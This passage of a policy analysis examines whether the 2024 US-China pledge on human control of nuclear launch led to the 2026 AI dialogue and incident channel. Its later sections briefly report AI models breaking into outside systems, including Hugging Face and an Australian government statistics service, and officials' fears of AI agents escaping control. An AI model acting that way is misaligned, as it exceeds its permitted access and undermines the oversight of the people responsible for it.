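The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It provides for annual meetings, expert working groups and special meetings ("The World and Japan" Database, *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*, 1998). Unlike the 1972 US-Soviet agreement, it contains no rules for ships or aircraft. The two countries added non-binding rules of behavior in 2014, and the maritime meetings now review how those rules are working.

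Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, offer an explanation for the 2014 rules other than the 1998 agreement. They find that China tends to cut off military contacts during a crisis and then negotiate new arrangements to repair relations. The 2014 rules followed a dispute over American charges against Chinese hackers, and China and the United States agreed on their first presidential phone link in 1998 after a confrontation over Taiwan.

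The maritime talks have been less resilient than the American–Soviet ones were. China suspended them in 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and the two militaries did not resume them until April 2024. They have continued since, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) reports that officers met in Shanghai in November 2026 and set the agenda for 2027. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, conclude that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see value in it. This does not show that such talks lead to larger agreements. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, which leads the American side, the maritime talks are not designed to resolve disagreements.

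The hotlines have done worse. After the presidential link, the two countries added a defense telephone link in 2008, video calls in 2015 and a cybercrime hotline in 2016. On paper this looks like steady progress. In crises, however, China has often not answered, even at the highest level:

- In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, President Jiang Zemin refused President Bill Clinton's call for several days.
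- In 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided, the foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador.
- In 2022, during the Pelosi visit, neither the defense secretary nor the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could reach his counterpart.
- In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the defense minister declined a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin.

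In the last case, American officials understood that the two countries had set up the defense link for this kind of event. A Chinese military spokesman, quoted by The Washington Times (2023), said the shootdown had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

Freeman and McFarland attribute the silence partly to Chinese suspicion that hotlines are "seatbelts for speeders" that make it safer for American forces to operate near China. They add that officials in China's hierarchical system will not speak to Washington until the top leaders have agreed on a position, which can take days. The defense link did work in late 2020, when China feared imminent military action and General Mark Milley used the link to assure his Chinese counterpart that Trump was not planning an attack.

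A first step can therefore lead to more agreements without changing what a government does when it matters. This is a reason to be cautious about the September 2026 incident channel, which works only if someone answers.

### Which first steps are forgotten

People who argue for first steps tend to cite the ones that worked, and histories of arms control devote little space to those that did not. This selection bias makes small steps look more effective than they are. If diplomats took 50 small steps and only five came before a major agreement, a history of those five would make success look normal, even though the success rate was one in ten. Some of those agreements might also have happened without the small steps.

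Some small first steps achieved little and have been forgotten. In 1958 experts from both blocs met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent surprise attacks, but reached no conclusive results. States in the Helsinki process, which produced the Stockholm rules, also tried to create a method for settling disputes peacefully. Valls reports that expert meetings on this failed in 1978 and 1984, and that states adopted a mechanism in 1991 but never used it. The Final Act's section on economic cooperation had similarly poor results. Western industrial countries' share of the Soviet bloc's foreign trade fell from almost a third in 1975 to less than a fifth by 1988, which Mutz attributes mainly to economic causes.

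The Helsinki comparison is especially informative because the same states agreed to the military and economic measures on the same date and in the same document. The military measures grew and the economic ones declined, so the existence of a first step cannot explain the difference.

### What the pledge lacks

| First step | Later agreement | Gap | Built-in follow-up | Did the first step help? |
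|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | SALT talks, 1969 | 6 years | None | Little sign of it |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Protocol on civilian ships, 1973 | 1 year | Annual review | Yes, directly |
| Helsinki measures, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986; conventional forces treaty, 1990 | 11 and 15 years | Follow-up conferences | Partly, but Soviet policy mattered more |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 21 years | Duty to negotiate, review conferences | Possibly |
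| Partial test ban, 1963 | Comprehensive ban, 1996, not in force | 33 years | Promise of further talks | It may have delayed it |
| US–China maritime agreement, 1998 | Rules of behavior, 2014 | 16 years | Annual meetings | Possibly |

The rules at sea and the Helsinki measures, the two cases with the best evidence of growth, had regular meetings where states had to account for their conduct. The Lima statement has no schedule of meetings, no means of verification and no promise of further talks.

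Adding annual meetings to the pledge would help less than the comparison with the navies suggests, because the navies had something to discuss. A captain can see when another ship comes too close, so each year's delegation arrived with a list of incidents, and the other side could visibly change its behavior. Military exercises are also hard to hide. But outsiders can't see whether a human really controls a launch decision, and the decision may never arise. The meetings would have little to review unless the two governments agreed to report something else, such as how they test AI for decision support or what went wrong when a warning system failed.

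The Helsinki signatories had dealt with their most dangerous territorial disputes before they began notifying each other of military maneuvers. The United States and China have no comparable settlement over Taiwan. That dispute stopped their maritime talks in 2022, and it could also interrupt a dialogue that grew out of the pledge.

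## What did it take to get China to agree in 2024?

China took a year to make the pledge, even though part of the case for it is that it is easy to make. American officials sought it repeatedly, in private talks and in public, from November 2023, and China did not agree until November 2024. The delay is better evidence of how hard it was for China to agree than the pledge's wording is.

### Woodside

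Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. A few days earlier, the *South China Morning Post*, citing unnamed sources, had reported that they would pledge to ban AI from autonomous weapons and from the control of nuclear warheads. Several experts found the nuclear pledge plausible. In Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023), Joe Wang, a former State Department official, calls it an easy goal because "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Tong Zhao, who studies Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the same outlet that the two sides might not be ready for a formal agreement.

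Zhao was right. Biden announced only that experts from both countries would meet to discuss the risks and safety of AI. The leaders set up no formal discussions on nuclear command, according to a *New York Times* report that Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* cites, and they left Sullivan to keep talking with Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official. So China accepted broad talks on AI a year before it accepted the narrow pledge, the reverse of the order in the gateway argument.

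Lawfare suggests reasons for China's caution that have little to do with wanting machines in the launch chain. The two governments had rarely discussed military AI with each other. Washington had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control, so it had nothing new to offer in exchange. A proposal can also look worse because an adversary made it, a bias known as reactive devaluation. Other states had doubts too, and that same month Washington dropped the sentence on nuclear weapons from its declaration on military AI because it feared putting off signatories.

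### The appeal of May 2024

In early May 2024 the United States publicly asked China and Russia to commit to human control of nuclear weapons. Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the State Department, told an online briefing that the United States, Britain and France had all made that commitment. "We would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation," he said, as The News reported. He wanted all five permanent members of the UN Security Council to make the statement.

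The form of Dean's appeal made it hard for Beijing to accept. Agreeing would have looked like complying with an American request, and because Dean addressed China and Russia together, it would also have invited comparison with Moscow's answer. China's defense ministry did not immediately respond.

### The Geneva talks

The AI talks that the presidents had promised at Woodside took place in Geneva on 14 May. American officials limited their scope in advance. One told reporters that the talks would not promote technical collaboration and that American technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation", according to a Reuters story in TechCentral. Those policies include the export controls that keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'*, adds that officials expected no joint statement and planned to discuss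 how each country defined "risk" and "safety".

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team, which also included Commerce Department officials. Their Chinese counterpart was Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to a Chinese summary translated by Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

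Later writers on Geneva usually blame a mismatch between the delegations. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, describes American technical experts who wanted to discuss extreme risks in detail and Chinese foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander give a similar account in their Brookings commentary.

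The official list of participants makes the mismatch between the delegations look less simple. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists the science ministry, the industry and information technology ministry, and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services in China, as part of the Chinese delegation. These bodies may have sent generalists, but China did not send only diplomats, and policy officials led both teams.

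The two sides' aims probably mattered more than their expertise. Four attendees told The Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Sullivan told the paper that Chinese officials were less preoccupied with artificial general intelligence than Americans were, and so found misalignment and loss of control rather abstract. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that China is so uninterested, since the heads of its leading AI laboratories have complained openly about how much a shortage of computing power holds them back.

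According to Geopolitechs, most Chinese experts outside government also cared more about China's right to develop AI, and about where American export controls would stop, than about extreme risks. Washington had therefore ruled out the subject that mattered most to Beijing, which considered Washington's own main concern speculative. Adding a few more engineers to the Chinese side would not have resolved this disagreement.

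Each government published its own summary the next day. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI "including by the PRC". The Chinese protested at American "restrictions and pressure" (as translated in PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*) and wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance. Both governments agreed that AI brought opportunities and risks.

Neither summary mentions nuclear weapons, but the subject seems to have come up. At a conference on 24 June, Chhabra disclosed that China did not accept the American policy on human control, and The Washington Times (2024) reported that at Geneva Beijing had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces. It quotes Chhabra only restating American policy and hoping that all countries will sign up to it. It paraphrases the refusal, so we do not know whether the Chinese objected to the principle, the proposed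 wording or the fact that Americans were asking.

Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, was more hopeful at the same conference. He thought China was reluctant to discuss anything that implied a limit on its growing arsenal but might talk about AI, because both countries understood some of the problems AI creates for nuclear command.

### The wording in Lima

Biden and Xi did not meet in person again until 16 November 2024, in Lima. The White House's account of what they agreed, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), closely matches the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). The main Chinese readout has a shorter passage on AI. Xinhua reporters Han and Yang filed it from Lima, and it appears in English as the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024).

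| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry | Main Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of AI | "address the risks of AI systems" | "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" | Nothing |
| Nuclear use | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same words | The same words |
| Military AI | "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner" | "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude when developing AI for the military domain" | Nothing |

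None of the nuclear passages mentions AI, although each is in a paragraph about it. A separate news brief, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), makes the connection explicit by adding "instead of AI" to the nuclear sentence. Some later accounts overstate the agreement. The Times describes Lima as an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which would have covered warning systems and communications as well as the decision to fire.

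The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggests that the position of the nuclear line, in the last sentence of the main text of China's readout, may reflect China's reluctance. That is weak evidence, because AI was the last topic the readout covered. A more interesting detail is that the readout keeps the nuclear clause but omits the affirmation that the risks of AI systems need to be dealt with, which appears in the foreign ministry's overview. Perhaps Chinese officials thought nuclear control was easier to explain to a wide audience. But the pledge is supposed to lead to cooperation on the risks of AI systems, and Beijing gave those risks less prominence than the pledge.

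The main readout also omits the call for "responsible" military AI. Zhao had observed a year earlier that China often refuses to endorse "responsible" practices in military technology because it considers the word politically loaded.

### Why it took a year

Reporters in Lima asked Sullivan what had changed, since two months earlier China had declined to endorse the military AI blueprint, which contained the same promise. He would not speak for Beijing. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," he said, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

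Sullivan has since said more. In his essay he cites the friction with Moscow and the wariness of American proposals, and he told The Times that Chinese officials see any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". He believed that Xi and Wang accepted the need for some cooperation on AI but felt much less urgency than the Americans did.

Sullivan's remarks to reporters in Lima make the fear of a trap easier to understand. He called human control a good place to start and said the two countries would "build from there" on nuclear risk. The prospect of larger promises to follow made the pledge attractive to American officials, but it may have been the main reason Chinese officials hesitated, since they had a growing arsenal to protect. That would also help explain why Beijing kept talking about AI in the year it suspended separate talks on nuclear arms.

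MacCarthy and Schonander see much less of a struggle. They argue in a Brookings commentary that each government wanted to keep humans in charge for its own reasons and neither made its promise conditional on the other's. The two sides negotiated "the timing and context of the announcement, not the adherence to the policy".

Some of the record supports them. Both governments promised to "maintain" human control, which implies that they already had it. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. Scheduling also explains some of the delay. The statement's value lay in both presidents endorsing it, which required a summit, and they had not held one since Woodside. The "more than a year" of negotiation may include many months in which nobody was arguing about the sentence.

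The Brookings commentary has less support for its assumption that China already had the policy. China first made such a statement in Lima, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), and the commentary cites no earlier Chinese text. Keaten's *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (2024) quotes the analyst Paul Scharre, who on the day of the talks called human control "a low bar to clear" and noted that China's military had not made the promise that the Pentagon made in 2022. If Beijing had seen no drawback to the statement, it could have made it when Dean asked, or endorsed the blueprint in September.

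The two governments may also have bargained over what the promise covered. The Washington Times described the American aim in June 2024 as a Chinese commitment to keep humans in the loop for actions related to nuclear command and control. The sentence that Xi accepted covers only the decision to use the weapons. We do not know who proposed the narrower wording, or whether the Americans ever proposed a broader one to China. If they did, Beijing won a meaningful concession, because the Lima statement does not cover China's warning systems or planning software.

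The Lima setting also suited Beijing, because Xi made the statement jointly with Biden and as his equal. Zhao said in 2023 that Chinese diplomacy aimed to counterbalance American efforts to set standards for AI, especially military AI. Signing an American declaration, or repeating a British, French and American formula on request, would have meant accepting rules set by others. An account from Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, presents the statement as a shared achievement, an "important consensus" that drew "a clear red line" on the militarization of AI. That overstates its scope, since the statement restricts the use of AI only in the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

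The timing made it even easier for Beijing to agree. Biden had nine weeks left in office, so Beijing could accept the sentence he wanted with little risk that he would ask for a further step.

Sullivan is our only source for the claim that differing from Moscow was difficult for China. He gives no evidence that Russia complained or that China had to make amends, and he has an interest in presenting his own agreement as hard-won. MacCarthy and Schonander also have an interest in how the agreement is described, because they recommend Lima as a model for AI talks without bargaining.

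Experienced negotiators seem to regard nuclear risk as one of the easier AI topics to discuss with China. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China to rate twelve topics for an AI dialogue. They rated only two as more likely than not to be feasible, and nuclear risk was one of them. The sample is tiny, Kimmel drew it from his own contacts, and the officials answered in 2026, when they knew that an agreement on nuclear use had been possible. Their answers suggest that nuclear risk is easy compared with other AI topics, but they rated few of those as likely to be feasible.

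Keeping the promise in the Lima statement most likely required China to give up nothing, but making it beside an American president was probably a small diplomatic concession. American officials therefore had reason to become only slightly more confident in Beijing.

The effort it took to get China to agree is a discouraging sign for harder agreements. Washington's request didn't require China to change its nuclear forces, but China still viewed it with suspicion for a year. A request to let foreigners test China's best AI models would meet the same suspicion and would also threaten commercial and military secrets.

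## Did the 2024 statement lead to the AI talks of 2026?

The 2024 statement probably did not lead to the talks, although it may have helped with one part of them. After the Lima statement, the United States and China went 22 months without an official dialogue on AI. They seem to have resumed talks because new models had become alarmingly good at hacking, and because a trade truce meant that their leaders were meeting often. Trade negotiators ran the new talks. The best evidence that the pledge mattered came only in November 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

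### The gap after Lima

Biden left office nine weeks after the Lima statement, and neither government announced a second round of the Geneva talks before then. The Trump administration held its first round of AI talks 20 months after taking office. Reuters reported on 21 July 2026 that the talks then in preparation would be the first official ones on AI under Trump (cited in Asia Times, 2026).

In 2025 the two governments were mostly occupied with a trade war. In October their negotiators agreed in Kuala Lumpur to suspend some tariffs and other restrictions until 10 November 2026, and Trump and Xi met in South Korea soon afterwards. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese promises on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chipmakers. In his own summary, Trump added that China would start buying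 American energy, but he did not present AI risk as a result of the meeting.

American and Chinese experts continued to meet outside government. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of meetings at universities and think tanks where these experts discuss the dangers of AI. Diplomats call such meetings Track Two because the participants do not speak for their governments. The meetings may have given officials ideas in 2026, but the experts did not need a nuclear pledge to meet.

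### Mythos and the Beijing summit

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company gave it only to selected organizations. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that high-level concern about AI risks then grew in both the United States and China. Both had reason to worry, since a criminal group with a similar model could attack Chinese banks as easily as American ones.

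Five weeks later, from 13 to 15 May, Trump visited Beijing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) says that he and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, Trump wanted the reset to open China's market to American business, while Xi wanted a predictable relationship in which Washington did not obstruct China's rise.

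The two governments also agreed at the summit to hold new talks on AI safety but announced few details. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* saw only "uncertain promise" in the new channels. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful and credited the summit with moving AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. The clearest sign of what Washington wanted was Bessent's remark about a protocol to keep AI models away from nonstate actors.

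Some of the reasons people gave for the talks that summer had little to do with trust. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that talking to Chinese officials gives Washington "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its failures and vulnerabilities. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai on 17 July. That explanation may fit the mood before the September summit, but it cannot explain an agreement the governments had already reached in May.

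### A dialogue inside the trade talks

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) presents the talks as preparation for possible agreements on trade, AI and other subjects at the summit.

Bessent then told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal AI dialogue, including an emergency line for AI safety incidents. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that he hoped to start working out protocols for the main risks, and that he named AI agents that escape control and nonstate actors, including those in cyberspace. He also discussed a case from that summer in which models belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bessent blamed OpenAI's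 management and said that laboratories could slow down whenever they wanted. He did not mention nuclear weapons in the reported remarks.

China's commerce ministry confirmed on 24 September that the first dialogue had taken place. *商务部：中美第八轮经贸磋商达成多项共识* (Jiao and Wang, 2026), a report for Chinese state radio, quotes the ministry's spokesman as saying that He and Bessent held it as the two sides' leaders "under the China–US economic and trade consultation mechanism". So the dialogue did run through the trade channel.

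China's Ministry of Commerce gave more detail four days later in *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026), an official's explanation of the trade round. The AI dialogue is the seventh of its ten headings, between financial services and the extension of the tariff truce, and gets three sentences. The two sides had agreed to set up the dialogue and had held its first session in the same round of talks. In that session, the two principals and their trade teams probably covered AI alongside coal, farm goods and airline routes, and specialists are unlikely to have had time to prepare a detailed exchange.

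Trump was publicly dismissive, telling the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, hours before he met Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Standing beside him, Xi then said that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to ensure that AI's development is "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) called this the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

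### The September agreement

Both governments published accounts of the Washington summit on 26 September, Beijing time. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the American account, and *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) compares it with the Chinese foreign ministry's.

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
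|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To discuss "risks and benefits related to SI" | To discuss the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November | In November, or by the end of it according to the commerce ministry |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A channel for communicating about AI incidents |

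The two texts agree on everything important, but they use different names for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Two days later, China's commerce ministry was still using "artificial intelligence", the ordinary Chinese term, in its own explanation. The difference is trivial, but it is a reason for caution when only one side reports that the leaders agreed on something.

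The incident channel is the most concrete product of the talks so far. Bessent wants either government to be able to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. The governments have published almost nothing else. EconoTimes points out that they have not said who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident, or what the recipient of a warning should do. Berkowitz also notes that they have not defined a reportable incident.

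The summer's incidents show how hard it may be to set criteria for using the channel. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered nonpublic parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. Washington could reasonably decide that this did not concern Beijing. It could also decide that the channel exists for events like this, in which an American model enters a foreign government's systems, since the next such system might be Chinese. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as cited by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria a technical failure could look like an attack. China's record of leaving calls unanswered in a crisis is another reason to doubt that the channel would work.

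The September accounts treat military matters separately. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The governments put AI incidents under the dialogue led by the Treasury and the vice premier, though they could have included them in that memorandum with other dangers of accidental war.

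### November and Shenzhen

The governments had promised another AI exchange in November. On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York nonprofit, that he expected the sides to swap best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report on the ChinaTechNews website. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary listed neither subject. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date.

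The day before, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese firms rent. Such controls had been China's main concern at Geneva, and loosening them had been one of Xi's chief requests in September. This time the limits did not stop the leaders from meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit.

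Bessent described the result on CNBC the next day. In the space of one interview, as Lawder and Chiacu report it, he gave three versions of what Trump and Xi had agreed:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- No "major military operation" should start "without a human being involved".

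The first version covers any military decision, while the other two cover only major ones. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved". An officer who switches on a swarm of drones in the morning is arguably involved in what they do that afternoon, and a small strike by an autonomous weapon might not count as a major operation. A nuclear launch would clearly be major, so the understanding covers the subject of the Lima statement, though with a looser standard.

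Neither government put the understanding in writing. China's account of Shenzhen repeated the general formula that AI should always stay under human control, and Trump spoke of the need for "joint guardrails" without explaining them. We therefore rely on one American official, Bessent, for the most important military promise on AI since Lima. He was describing a meeting that had just ended and had no obvious reason to invent the understanding. But he could have made a vague exchange between the two leaders sound firmer than it was, as the White House may have done with the agreement about the term "super intelligence".

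It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri's column on what the dialogue should discuss next, still carried a note that the exchange was due that month. Neither government appears to have announced one by 5 December. They may have counted the Shenzhen summit as the exchange, because Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet there to discuss AI risks and the incident line. Otherwise, the dialogue missed its first deadline. Counting the summit would make the second session part of a leaders' meeting, much as the first was part of trade talks.

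The next opportunity is the G20 summit of large economies in mid-December at Trump's golf club near Miami, where he and Xi would meet for the fourth time this year. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported in July that American officials had thinned out the summit's agenda and saw it largely as a setting for that meeting. Neither side has published plans for AI there. Lawder and Chiacu expect the leaders to deal with unfinished trade business, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each country and the truce, which now runs until 10 January 2027.

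### Timing and trigger

The Beijing summit began 543 days after the Lima pledge and 36 days after the Mythos announcement. The US and China held no official talks on AI between the pledge and the announcement, then agreed at the summit to hold them. This timing does not prove that Mythos caused the agreement, because Trump and Xi were already going to meet and might have discussed AI anyway.

The subjects of the talks are also consistent with Mythos having prompted them. Officials on both sides became more worried after its release, and the American negotiator spoke of hackers, nonstate actors and runaway agents.

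The gap between the pledge and the talks is strong evidence against the idea that working habits linked them, but hardly any evidence against the idea that shared wording did. A negotiator who needed to reopen the subject in 2026 might have found it useful that Xi had already agreed with an American president on one danger from AI. We can't tell from the dates alone whether this happened.

### Channel and people

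National security and foreign policy officials ran the Biden-era contacts, including the Geneva talks. The 2026 talks were led by a treasury secretary and a vice premier responsible for trade talks, and there is no public sign that either man worked on the 2024 Lima statement.

China's commerce ministry called the September session the "first" AI dialogue. It may have meant only the first within the trade mechanism, but if the government saw the new talks as a continuation of Geneva and Lima, it could easily have mentioned them. Former American officials did connect the talks to earlier ones. Chow's article calls them a "renewed" dialogue, but the earlier dialogue it refers to is the Geneva meeting, which took place six months before the pledge.

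The AI talks of 2026 grew out of trade talks. According to the commerce ministry, the two countries' economic teams had held eight rounds of talks since the previous year. They knew each other, had earlier agreements to protect, and faced a deadline that obliged them to keep meeting. When AI became urgent, the two leaders assigned it to these teams. This resembles the habit of joint problem-solving that Leon Lindberg expected among European officials. The nuclear pledge had no comparable group of officials behind it.

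There may have been more continuity among career staff in the State Department or the Chinese foreign ministry, some of whom may have drafted papers for both sets of talks. Xi is the most obvious link, since he approved both the Lima sentence and the 2026 agreements. We cannot tell how much the Lima sentence influenced his approval of the later agreements, but his choice of He Lifeng suggests that he saw the talks mainly as part of the economic relationship.

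### Wording

Lonergan thinks China's September 2026 statement that AI must be kept under human control echoes the 2024 Lima statement. The same idea appears in Xi's remarks at the White House and in China's account of the Shenzhen meeting, so the repetition is deliberate.

The phrase is older than Lima, however. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in October 2023, already calls on developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. That was 13 months before Lima and a month before Woodside. The initiative is also closer to the 2026 wording, because both refer to human control of AI itself or its development, while the Lima statement refers to human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". If Xi's speechwriters borrowed from an earlier text, it was most likely China's own initiative.

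The phrase was also common in 2026. Roytburg notes that speakers at the UN Security Council used nearly the same language the day before Xi's remarks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wanted AI that "demonstrably remains under our control", and Pakistan's foreign minister spoke of retaining human judgment and control.

The influence may have run the other way in 2024. A flagship Chinese document already included human control of AI, so human control of nuclear weapons may no longer have looked like a purely American idea, making a sentence about it easier for Chinese officials to accept. If so, the Lima statement was partly a result of China's general AI policy, and it is unsurprising that the policy outlived the statement.

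Bessent's words are closer in subject to the Lima statement, because he was describing military decisions. But he spoke of humans being "involved" and of "human judgment", and the Pentagon and Congress had used the language of human judgment for autonomous weapons, so his wording need not have come from Lima. Lawder and Chiacu report no reference to Lima in his interview. That is only weak evidence against a link, since a member of Trump's cabinet would be unlikely to credit Biden.

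### Scope

Cooperation in 2026 went well beyond nuclear launch, as Sullivan had hoped. But if officials had been extending the Lima sentence step by step, they would have moved first to decision support, then to military AI, and finally to civilian models.

In 2026 the United States and China moved roughly from general AI risks to military ones, rather than outward from the nuclear pledge. In May and September they agreed to discuss AI risks in general, and the American side was most concerned about hackers, nonstate actors and escaped AI agents. Bessent added the testing of civilian models on 10 November. The leaders took up AI in military decisions only in Shenzhen, and they have not publicly returned to nuclear warning systems.

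If Bessent's account is right, the talks started in an economic forum and later produced a military promise. This order is also relevant to the fear that a nuclear pledge draws AI talks into military diplomacy.

### Other explanations

The trade truce best explains why the two governments were able to talk. Bessent said in September that relations had largely stabilized again since the negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur the previous autumn. The truce led to a series of summits, and governments need results from summits. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts in September looked like an effort to make the new stability "more durable and institutionalized".

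In the September round, the two governments also set up a trade board, an investment board and a working group on agriculture. No pledge about principles preceded any of these. When Washington and Beijing are on good terms, they evidently create forums for whatever subjects they are discussing, so we would expect them to start an AI dialogue then.

But the truce alone does not explain why AI was on the agenda. Trump and Xi met on similar terms in the autumn of 2025 and did not agree to hold AI talks. Between that meeting and the one in Beijing, Anthropic announced Mythos, a dangerous new model. The truce and the shock of Mythos together explain most of what happened, and neither has much to do with nuclear weapons.

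Pressure from AI companies is a weaker explanation, at least for the start of the talks. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown and OpenAI's Sam Altman also scaled back his company's development. On 23 September both men asked the UN Security Council for shared rules, and Amodei proposed a global alert system. These events came at least three months after the Beijing summit, and the UN appeal came three days after Bessent and He discussed the incident line.

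The companies mattered in other ways. Anthropic alarmed officials by announcing what its model could do, and OpenAI's accidents gave Bessent something concrete to discuss. The executives' support may also have made it easier for the administration to defend a line of communication with Beijing, though Trump said publicly the following morning that he did not want to change anything.

The limits analysts saw in September apply whichever explanation is right. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes "aggressive action together" very difficult.

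### Did the pledge make the talks easier?

A defender of the pledge can accept all this and still argue that the pledge made the talks a little more likely or a little quicker to arrange, even if Mythos and the truce brought them about. No document rules this out, and officials might not notice such an influence on themselves.

A rough calculation shows how much credit this would give the pledge. Suppose that, with the truce and Mythos but without the pledge, the chance of official AI talks by the end of 2026 was 80 percent, and that the pledge raised it to 85 percent. Imagine 100 histories of this kind, all with the pledge. In 85 of them the two governments hold talks, and in 80 of those they would have done so anyway. The pledge made the difference in 5 of the 85, so there is about a 6 percent chance that it was needed for the talks we actually saw:

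(0.85 − 0.80) ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.06.

If the chance had been only 40 percent without the pledge and 60 percent with it, the answer would be one in three. The numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that the pledge never made talks less likely. But they show that the argument depends on how likely the talks were without the pledge. China agreed to broad AI talks at Woodside a year before it accepted the nuclear sentence, and in September 2026 the two governments set up new forums on several subjects where they had no pledge. Both facts suggest that the chance was already high and that the first calculation is closer to the truth than the second.

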